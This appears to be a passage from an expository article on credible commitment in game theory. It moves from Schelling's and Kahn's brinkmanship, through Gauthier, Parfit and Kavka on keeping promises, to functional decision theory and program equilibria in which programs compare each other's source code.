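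A delegate may also have discretion but different incentives from the person they act for. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Economists call the deliberate use of such differences strategic delegation. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) analysed owners who reward their managers for sales as well as profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 60 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose one owner judges the manager on profit plus 15 for every unit sold, and the rival knows it. That manager sells 30 units, the rival's best reply is to sell only 15, and the firms earn 450 and 225. The first owner gains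 by hiring a manager who does not maximise the firm's profit. But if both owners set such incentives, each choosing the best bonus given the other's choice, each firm earns only 288.

A penalty owed to a third party, such as the house buyer's $5,000 bet, also makes conceding more expensive. The buyer would gain less than $4,000 at any price above $16,000, so a $4,000 bet would have been enough. To stop the seller from paying the third party to cancel the bet, Schelling suggests betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

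### The steering wheel

In 1959 the philosopher Bertrand Russell condemned nuclear policy by comparing it to Chicken. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, used the comparison to discuss tactics. In his *On Escalation* (1965), a driver gets into the car visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. Kahn observed that this driver wins if the opponent is watching, but has a problem if the opponent is not watching or does the same thing.

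Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the driver cannot undo it, since an opponent who suspects there is a spare under the seat may keep going. Schelling gives the everyday example of numbered parking tickets, which cannot be erased. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the motorist gains nothing by threatening him.

The opponent must also see the act. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but plans to announce it a few days later. An American bomber attacks first. (What agents can do when they see each other's commitments only imperfectly is a separate problem.)

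The opponent must understand the act as well as see it. A driver who sees a steering wheel fly past must realise that it came from the other car, which can no longer turn. *The Art of Commitment* compares threatening someone who cannot understand the threat to telling a new puppy that you will beat it if it wets the floor.

Finally, a player must commit before the opponent does and while the opponent can still swerve. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which assigns responsibility for an accident to whoever could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. A successful commitment leaves that last chance to the opponent. Protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer rely on the same principle. Their threat is fully credible once the driver can stop faster than they can get out of the way.

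Unlike the missing wheel, the alcohol and dark glasses leave the driver able to swerve but suggest that he may not have the sense to do so. Kahn called this the "rationality of irrationality", meaning that a person may gain from acting irrationally or from being expected to. In a collection of his remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he says that a reckless leader who was mad, or could convincingly pretend to be, would have an important advantage in negotiations. He thought a totalitarian state might be able to use this tactic but a democracy with democratic allies could not. Schelling also doubted that a government with a duty to appear responsible could cultivate a reputation for impulsiveness.

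### Threats that leave something to chance

A driver who can't remove the steering wheel may still be able to create a risk. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, intending the risk but not the disaster, it may tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

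Suppose a driver sets off a process that will cause a crash with probability x if the opponent refuses to yield. If there is no crash, the driver gives way and the opponent wins 5. Refusing is then worth, on average,

-9x + 5(1 - x) = 5 - 14x

Yielding is worth 1, so the opponent does better to yield once x exceeds 4/14, or 2/7. A crash risk of about 29% can therefore make the opponent yield, just as the threat of a certain crash would.

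The smaller threat is also safer for the person making it. Let q be the probability that the opponent refuses anyway, perhaps out of pride. A threat of a certain crash is worth 5(1 - q) - 9q, or 5 - 14q, which is better than giving way for 1 only if q is below 2/7. With x at 30%, a refusal leaves the threatener with an average of -2 (a 30% chance of -9 and a 70% chance of 1). The threat is then worth 5 - 7q, which is better than giving way if q is below 4/7. A driver can therefore make the partial threat against an opponent up to twice as likely to refuse as the certain threat would allow.

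The driver must not be able to switch off the risk at will, or the opponent could refuse to yield and expect the driver to switch it off. A real risk can build up in small steps, each of which is worth taking. Suppose one person rocks a boat to make another yield. One more rock carries a 2% chance of disaster, and the person rocking the boat plans to give up if it fails. With the payoffs from Chicken, the extra rock needs just over a 5% chance of making the other person yield to be worthwhile. But both people may reason this way. Risks they have already survived give neither a reason to stop, so the total risk can rise far above what either would have accepted at the start.

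Schelling uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. The American naval blockade could not remove the Soviet missiles already in Cuba, but it threatened a clash at sea between American warships and Soviet merchant ships. Once the navy was in place, the Soviet government had the next move and still had time to call its ships back. Schelling notes that the navy could physically have avoided a clash, but that President Kennedy's public declaration had made this almost impossible diplomatically.

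Kahn called escalation a "competition in risk-taking". A review of his book in The New York Review of Books quotes his warning that anyone who takes risks "may be unlucky and lose the gamble". The outcome in Cuba does not show that the risk was small, because a dangerous gamble can end well.

### Threats, promises and who gains

A threat commits an agent to do something harmful if the other side does not comply, and a promise commits it to do something the other side wants if the other side complies. A successful threat, unlike a successful promise, never has to be carried out. A threat can therefore be far larger than necessary without any extra burden on the agent making it, provided that it is believed and works, whereas a promise should be no larger than necessary.

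Most threats also depend on a promise. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stop only if stopping will prevent the shot. *The Art of Commitment* argues that this assurance is easier to give when the aim is to deter someone from acting, because each day that the person stays back and nobody shoots confirms it. When the aim is to make someone act, such as by withdrawing from a territory, that person must worry that complying will lead to further demands.

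Whether self-binding benefits both sides depends on the game. Suppose the players move in turn, and the second can commit in advance to copying the first player's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this conditional commitment gives the first player a reason to cooperate, since cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The second player needs the commitment only to make his promise to cooperate in return credible, because defecting against a defector is already in his interest (1 rather than 0).

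In Chicken, if the second mover is bound to copy the first, the first mover gets -9 for daring and 3 for swerving. She swerves, and both get 3. The second mover can do better still by committing to dare whatever she does.

| Game played in turn | Second mover's commitment | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Copy the first mover | 2 | 2 |
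| Chicken | None | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | Copy the first mover | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken | Always dare | 1 | 5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment raises the total payoff from 2 to 4, and both players gain. In Chicken, the total is 6 in every row, so any gain to the second mover is a loss to the first. If the drivers would otherwise choose at the same time and at random, a visible commitment to dare also removes the risk of a crash. This raises the total from 16/3 to 6, but the committed driver gains 7/3 and the other loses 5/3.

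### Hostages

When a promise would benefit both sides but no court will enforce it, the person making it can hand over something valuable as security. Schelling notes that ancient enemies exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and married their children to each other. In a 1956 essay, he suggests a solution for a kidnapper who cannot trust his prisoner to stay silent. The prisoner could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the prisoner talked.

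Suppose Rose hands over her cap first, and Bill leaves her an object worth h to him, which she will return when he delivers his own cap. Like a deposit, the object gives him enough reason to deliver if h is greater than 1. But Rose may be tempted to keep it. The economist Oliver Williamson discussed this problem in *Credible Commitments* (1983), which treats many business arrangements as exchanges of hostages. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

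A family photograph therefore makes a better hostage than cash. It binds Bill because he would hate to lose it, and Rose has little use for it. Rose could still demand a ransom of up to h for its return. If each holds something the other values, both have a reason to complete the exchange. Companies can do something similar by buying shares in each other, which gives each a stake in the other's success.

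### When the other driver does not yield

The standard objection to these tactics is that they turn a misunderstanding into a disaster. If the opponent looks away at the wrong moment, or sees the wheel and refuses to swerve, the committed driver can no longer prevent the crash. Let q now be the probability that the opponent drives on regardless of the commitment. Throwing out the wheel then has an expected payoff of 5 - 14q, compared with 8/3 in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random. The advantage disappears when q reaches 1/6, which is when the opponent is five times as likely to swerve as to drive on.

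An opponent can also benefit from being hard to threaten. Schelling observes that a person who is known to be unreachable, obstinate or unable to understand a threat may never receive one. But this helps only if the other side knows about it before committing, because once the wheel is gone, an opponent who refuses to swerve loses 10. If both sides try to be the one who cannot yield, they may commit to incompatible positions, which is a central problem in the later literature on commitment races.

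The objection limits what we can conclude from the simple game, though it does not show that self-binding never works. The tactic requires an opponent who is rational enough to yield, yet some of its most striking versions depend on a threatener who may not be rational. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that Schelling's main insights depend on recognising the limits of game theory and rational choice, although he often referred to both.

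Schelling cautioned that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and that neither side may know exactly how strong a commitment is. A loophole can defeat one. The Western commitment to defend West Berlin was clear because Western troops occupied it, but the commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligation as not requiring them to knock it down. Schelling thought the Soviet government had probably expected this.

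Warnings can also fail. In 1950 China tried to tell the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans either did not receive the message, did not understand it or did not believe it, and they kept advancing. *The Art of Commitment* remarks that when communication fails, it is hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver is at fault.

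To reduce these dangers, Schelling mainly advised dividing a large threat into small ones where possible. A recipient may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, because stopping the aid would hurt both sides. A donor who threatens a small cut for each small misuse can carry out the first threat with little loss, which gives the recipient evidence about whether the donor will carry out the next. This does not work for an act that cannot be divided. If a single large threat fails, both sides would prefer that the threatener not carry it out, but they may disagree about how to undo the commitment, because the threatener will want to save a reputation for firmness and the other side will want to keep what it gained by refusing.

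## Keeping promises by disposition

A court can make a promise credible by penalizing a breach, and a driver in a game of chicken can make a threat credible by throwing away the steering wheel, which removes the option to swerve. Some philosophers think a promise can be credible without a penalty or a lost option, if the person making it is disposed to keep promises and others can see this. Similar questions arise in the study of self-control, where people cannot trust their later selves.

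### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their ears with wax, so that he can hear the song and still sail home. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out Elster's definition, which says that agents commit themselves when they act now to leave themselves fewer options later, provided this is easier than resisting temptation unaided.

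Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic precommitment, which works only if the other party knows about it, from nonstrategic precommitment, which doesn't depend on that. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel is useless unless the other driver notices. The ropes would hold Ulysses even if the Sirens didn't know about them.

Elster had by then revised his earlier account. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) distinguishes the reasons people have for binding themselves from the devices they use. Anger can be a reason, when people bind themselves against it, or a device, when they commit themselves to it to get their way. Elster also no longer thought self-binding was the essence of making a constitution. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others.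 Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and pointed out that Ulysses had also stopped the rowers' ears.

A firm rule can sometimes bind a person as well as an external constraint would. *Precommitments* describes two hypothetical people who enjoy meat but object to paying for factory farming. Mary judges each dish separately, so she has to ask who supplies the restaurant and whether her order will affect what it buys. Jane follows a rule of eating no animal products, so she has less to work out and fewer chances to talk herself into an exception.

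Verbeek argues that even a single decision can bind the person who makes it. His Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home but knows that he will want to join his friends when he passes their bar. Elster's remedy would be to take another street. Verbeek thinks Ulysses can simply decide to go home, because a plan gives him a reason not to reopen the question. He could still enter the bar, but doing so would no longer be rational. It makes sense for him to decide early because he has reason to distrust the judgement he will make at the door.

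Bill has no such grounds in the cap exchange. Once he has Rose's cap, he can correctly judge that keeping both caps is better for him. If keeping his promise is rational, it must be for some other reason.

### When the disposition pays

Gauthier proposed such a reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximizers, which always choose the act they expect to be best for themselves, with constrained maximizers, which cooperate with agents they believe to be constrained maximizers and defect against the rest. Gauthier argued that self-interested agents would choose to become constrained maximizers because others would then cooperate with them.

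Gauthier (1994) illustrates the argument in *Assure and Threaten* by adapting David Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's, and both would gain by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and does not care about his neighbour, so once he has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the first farmer is a straightforward maximizer, he can't sincerely say he will return the help, so he harvests alone. If he is the kind of person who would return it, he gets the help and is better off even after returning it.

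Whether this disposition benefits the people who have it in general depends on how well others can recognise it. Suppose people meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one and cooperates with it. Otherwise both players defect and each gets 1.

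Compared with this baseline of 1, a constrained maximizer gains 1 by cooperating with its own kind, which happens with probability rp. It loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 - r)q. Its expected payoff is therefore

1 + rp - (1 - r)q

A straightforward maximizer gains 2 whenever it exploits a constrained one, so it expects

1 + 2rq

The first is larger when rp exceeds (1 + r)q. Dividing both sides by rq gives the condition

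p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With p at 60% and q at 20%, both kinds of agent have an expected payoff of 1.2. If p rises to 80%, constrained maximizers expect 1.3 and straightforward maximizers still expect 1.2.

The threshold is about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained maximizers and 11 if only one in ten is. The disposition therefore has trouble spreading when few people have it. If p is three times q, it is advantageous only when more than half the population already has it. People who can only guess each other's dispositions never benefit from it, because p/q is then 1 and the threshold is at least 2.

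Gauthier claimed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can read them imperfectly. The formula shows that this may not be enough, because if others do only slightly better than guessing, p/q is still far below 2.

### Three decision theories on the hitchhiker

The hitchhiker who has reached town and owes the driver $1,000 faces the same problem as Bill, and decision theories differ on what he should do. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. The hitchhiker therefore shouldn't pay, because paying now can't cause a ride that has already happened. While he was still in the desert, it would have been rational under the theory to sign an enforceable contract or take a pill that would make him pay, but the theory gives him no other way to bind himself.

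Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. It tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs or someone predicts it. The driver predicted what the traveller's procedure would recommend in town. If it had recommended keeping the money, the traveller would probably still be in the desert, so he pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends paying, because it tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation.

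Paying is the best policy even if the driver is not very perceptive. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver judges travellers of either kind correctly with probability a. Paying is then worth $999,000a on average, and not paying is worth $1,000,000(1 - a), so paying is better once a is slightly above 50%. Much less translucency is needed here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the ride is worth a thousand times what it costs.

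Readers of *Precommitments* disagreed about whether functional decision theory removes the need for commitment. One said that the theory solves the hitchhiker's problem without precommitment in the usual sense, though it could also be said to have precommitments built in. The author replied that the theory succeeds because it gives an agent more power to precommit, while causal decision theory gives it almost none.

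The disagreement is partly about what "commitment" means. An agent that follows functional decision theory arrives in town with every option open and chooses to pay, so it has not made a commitment in the sense of a restriction it places on itself in advance. But it had one all along if a commitment is anything that makes an agent reliably resist a later temptation. The two approaches also differ in practice, because Ulysses needed Circe's warning to prepare, whereas the functional agent can act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act even in a situation it never foresaw. The driver still has to be able to detect the agent's reasoning, though, and the theory does not make that reasoning visible.

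The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that functional decision theory requires too much of agents. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The agent can see a bomb in the left box that will kill anyone who takes that box, while taking the right box costs a small fee. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there only because it expected the agent to take the right box, and its predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents disposed to take it almost never find a bomb there and avoid the fee. MacAskill finds this absurd for an agent who can see the bomb. Defenders reply that the policy is best on average and that this agent has been extraordinarily unlucky.

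### Is it rational to keep the promise?

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a case in which keeping one's word benefits nobody. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and the money arrives the next morning, hours before you would drink. You are free to change your mind, but the contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or betting that you will drink.

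Kavka argued that winning the money would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible. You cannot intend to drink while planning to change your mind, and you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka thought that intentions rest on reasons for acting, so people cannot intend something at will, just as they cannot believe something at will.

Gauthier replied that a rational person would form the intention, win the money and drink. Most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths, to win the million. Making up one's mind to drink wins the same money without the night on the couch. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He held that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, including the opportunities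 it opens up. If the best way of deliberating leads to drinking, then drinking is rational.

Levy (2009) rejects this conclusion in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. Intending to drink the toxin is rational because the intention earns the money, but drinking it earns nothing and hurts. Levy argues that Gauthier has not ruled out a third possibility, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

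Parfit had defended the idea that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, which he called rational irrationality. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) uses an example he credits to Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug but irrational to burn the manuscripts, which did nothing to persuade the robber. He argues that on Gauthier's view burning them would also be rational, because it results from a disposition that benefits the man.

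By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed his view, holding that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. Bill meets this condition when he keeps his promise, since he gets 2 and would have got 1 without the exchange. A driver in Chicken who threatens to dare, and does so even though his opponent doesn't swerve, gets -9 when he could have had 1 by giving way. So a rational agent can sincerely promise but normally can't sincerely threaten. Gauthier admitted that this undercut his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

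The condition also rules out some useful promises. Suppose exchanging help is worth 8 to a farmer with probability 80% and nothing otherwise, while doing without help is worth 5. Promising to return the help is worth 6.4 on average. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so he would break it. His neighbour would get 10 if he were sure to reciprocate, but she gets only 8 on average if he reciprocates only when lucky. She gets 9 by not helping, so she refuses. Gauthier's answer was to assess whole policies instead of single promises. But this permits some threats again, because a firm may benefit overall from a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices, even when a particular act of retaliation loses money.

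Parfit's main objection is that a disposition can be useful to acquire but harmful to act on later. In his example, a man on a desert island makes himself ignore all threats so that his companion cannot enslave him, and this once saves his life. Then, just as a rescue party lands, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that has done more good than harm over one's life, the man should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the disposition still be useful when the agent acts on it. But trustworthiness is useful mainly while people are negotiating. When it is time to keep a promise, a person who could secretly break it would often do better without being trustworthy.

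Parfit and Gauthier agree that people should become trustworthy if this will make their lives go better. Their credibility depends mostly on whether they can do so while believing it will be irrational to keep their promises. Gauthier thought a person who knew they were rational could not sincerely promise to do something they expected to be irrational. But Parfit thought people could acquire some such dispositions, if necessary by indirect means such as drugs or hypnosis.

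### Why not merely appear trustworthy?

Parfit pointed out that it would be even better to seem trustworthy and break one's promises whenever doing so benefited oneself. Gauthier first replied that people are too translucent to do this reliably. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up that claim and argued instead that the benefits of promising sincerely outweigh what people lose by keeping promises they could have broken. Parfit asked what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with lying, and concluded that Gauthier still needed the original claim. The formula supports Parfit's conclusion. If skilful liars raise q from 15% to 30% while p stays at 60%, p/q falls from 4 to 2, and honesty is no longer advantageous in an evenly divided population.

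Gauthier also did not explain how agents would acquire the disposition, as *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes. The economist Robert Frank suggested a mechanism in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins's summary of the theory, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt can stop people from cheating when they calculate that it would benefit them, and anger can drive them to punish a cheat however much they lose by it. Others can read these emotions in involuntary expressions, which are hard to fake.

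Frank tested part of this idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. After a short conversation, people predicted each other's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, although everyone knew the game was coming and had a reason to deceive. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three further studies, reanalysed all the known replications and confirmed the result. This supports translucency, but beating chance is not enough to satisfy the formula. If people recognise both kinds of agent equally well, so that q = 1 - p, they must be right more than 75% of the time for the disposition to be advantageous in an evenly divided population.

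The evidence that particular expressions are hard to fake is weaker. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment in which people talked before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether the smiles were genuine or contrived. Their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return.

In another of their experiments, one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Before the offer, the proposer saw a message and a short video from the other player. When the message demanded 70%, proposers offered more if the face in the video was angry than if it was neutral. Anger made no difference when the message demanded 50%, which was already believable. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger makes doubtful threats more credible. But the face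 belonged to an actress they had trained to look angry, so the experiment also shows that a performer can produce the signal on request.

If a fake signal earns the same trust as a real one, evolution should favour people who display guilt or warmth without being bound by it. The game theorist Binmore (2006) writes that he is weary of seeing the idea of reliably visible dispositions revived after Gauthier and Frank. In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue that Frank's theory depends on a version of constrained maximization and so inherits the objections to it.

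*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes Frank's partial answer, which is that the more people lose by meeting a cheat, the more strongly evolution will favor the ability to detect one. The same reasoning implies that evolution will favor deception more strongly when cheats gain more. The result could be an arms race that neither side wins, in which most people cooperate and a few successfully exploit them.

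## Conditional commitments and programs that compare source code

Gauthier's translucent people have to judge each other from faces and voices, which a good liar can control. A computer program's whole disposition is in its source code, which another program can read. Suppose Bill and Rose each send a program to carry out the cap exchange, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. The programs may then be able to cooperate without a court, a deposit or any prospect of meeting again, provided that the disclosed code is the code that actually runs.

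### Why matching the other side's action is not enough

Rose can solve the dilemma by binding herself to hand over her cap if and only if Bill hands over his. But if Bill makes the same commitment and they act simultaneously, the two commitments don't determine whether both hand over their caps or both keep them. If Bill instead commits to matching Rose and Rose commits to doing the opposite of Bill, no outcome satisfies both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

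They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment instead of on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then fix a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. Both advertisements exist before anyone sets a price, so neither shop has to wait for the other.

### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to computer programs. Take an ordinary two-player game with payoffs u₁ and u₂. In the program game, player 1 chooses a program p₁ from a set PROG₁ while player 2 chooses p₂ from a set PROG₂. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action, or the probabilities with which to choose among actions. If p₁(p₂) is what p₁ outputs after reading p₂, player 1's payoff is

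U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁))

and player 2's payoff has the same form. The two programs are a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

The rules must also cover programs that never halt, because two programs that each run the other to predict its action could run forever. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions the alternative of assigning a default action, such as defection, to any program that does not halt.

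### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The best-known program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The table compares it with two programs that ignore their input. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Exact-copy program | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
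| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Bill and Rose both submit the exact-copy program, each gets 2. If Bill submits any other program, the texts differ and Rose's program defects. Bill then gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Rose is in the same position, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Defection still dominates cooperation in the underlying game. But the dominance argument compares Bill's two actions while holding Rose's action fixed, and Bill now chooses a text instead of an action. If he switches to a text that defects, he also changes what Rose's program does.

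Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) imagines a tournament with these payoffs in which every program plays every other program once. If five entries are exact-copy programs and five always defect, each exact-copy program gets 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each defector, totaling 13, while each defector gets 9. With only two exact-copy programs among the ten entries, each would get 10 and each defector would still get 9. The exact-copy program needs only one copy of itself to gain an advantage because no other program can fool it, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximizers do badly when they are rare because straightforward maximizers sometimes fool them.

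Comparing source code also avoids the problem of faked emotions. Biologists call it a "green-beard effect" when a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with that label. Mutants that have the label but don't help can exploit the rest. Howard points out that when programs compare source code, the label is the gene itself, so a program cannot have one without the other.

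Someone might object that two identical programs are a single player. Howard replies that each program could compare only the subroutine the other uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two could otherwise differ. One could also write two different programs that each recognise the other but not itself.

### How a program recognises its own text

A program that looks for an exact copy of itself seems to need its own text inside it, and that text would need another copy inside it, and so on forever. Howard avoids this by writing the program as a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks, so one quotation is enough to check both parts. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions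 as data, and a closing line. It goes through the data twice, first to check the other program's instructions and then its data.

A quine is a program that reproduces its own text. Tennenholtz's programs don't need to do this because his language has a built-in name for a program's own text. He traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who observed that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to follow and as a file to read.

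More than one person invented the exact-copy program. The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered only when his own article was about to be printed. Howard was developing Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes an entire text as a single number. The economist Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

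### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, the folk theorem for programs. Any outcome that players can produce by choosing their strategies independently, at random if they like, can occur in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most that player can get when the others do all they can to keep the payoff down. It is 1 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply to a defector is to defect, and Chicken, where the best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve.

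To prove this, Tennenholtz constructs a single program that every player submits. It contains each player's part in the agreed outcome, along with the strategies that would hold each player to their threat point. The program compares every other player's text with its own. If all of them match, it plays its owner's part in the agreed outcome, and if one differs, it plays its owner's part in punishing that player. Anyone who deviates alone therefore gets at most their threat point, which is no better for them than the agreed outcome.

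Folk theorems for repeated games rely on similar punishments, but players in those games can't punish a deviation until a later round. Programs that compare source code detect a deviation before anyone acts, so a single round is enough. In Chicken, for example, both drivers swerving becomes an equilibrium outcome. If one driver submits a different program, the other driver's program goes straight, and the deviator gets at most 1 instead of 3.

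### Lawyers and lotteries

Kalai and colleagues show that this approach does not require computers. They define a commitment device as anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium. The arrangement is voluntary, because either spouse can act without a lawyer and choose an action that the other's lawyer cannot foresee.

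Their folk theorem for two players goes further than Tennenholtz's because it includes outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Suppose each of two players can fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Tossing a coin for the prize would give each player 5 on average. But if each independently fights with probability p, each expects

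2p² + 10p(1 - p)

which is never more than 3⅛.

Kalai and colleagues simulate a coin toss without a mediator. In a simple version, each player submits the number 1 or 2 along with the agreed rule. The first player gets the prize if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. A player who picks a number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other picks. If a player submits a different rule, the other player's device fights, so the deviator gets a payoff of at most 2.

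The choice of device can also convey information. In another of their examples, treasure is buried in one of three places, each equally likely, and two people must dig together to get it. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they cannot communicate, their chance of finding it is at most 2/3. Suppose each can choose a "stubborn" or a "flexible" device. The stubborn device stays at home. The flexible one goes to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always find it.

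### Contracts that refer to other contracts

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, studied contracts whose terms depend on the other players' contracts. One of their examples is tax agreements between US states. Pennsylvania does not tax people who work there but live in a state that has a reciprocal agreement with it. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents. Each state therefore needs a law that exempts residents of any state with the same kind of law. Written out in full, such a law would exempt residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state, and so on without end.

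Peters and Szentes allow any contract that players can write in a formal language that includes arithmetic, and they show that some of these contracts refer to themselves. They object to adding a special "reciprocal contract" to the list of contracts that players may sign, because that builds in the desired result. Each contract has a Gödel number, and one contract can make an action depend on another's number. A contract can refer to itself by describing how to calculate its own number. It can't contain the number, because inserting it would change the text and hence the number.

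A contract that refers to itself can start as a template with a blank, x. Under the template, a player cooperates if and only if the other contract's number equals the number of the text produced by inserting x into the blank in template number x. Inserting the template's own number into its blank completes the contract. The text described in the condition is then the finished contract itself, so a player cooperates only if the other contract has the same number, which means it is an exact copy.

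These contracts yield a folk theorem when all the players know everything about the game, but when players have private information, the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central planner could achieve. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes as a further limitation that the model includes agents that are not computable, so unlike Tennenholtz's programs, they cannot all run on a real machine.

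### Good and bad equilibria

These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. If Bill and Rose both submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing only their own program, so this is also an equilibrium. Other equilibria are unequal. Suppose they both submit a program under which Rose always hands over her cap and Bill hands over his two times in three. Bill gets 7/3 on average and Rose gets 4/3. Rose would prefer an equal exchange, but if she alone submits a different program, she gets at most 1.

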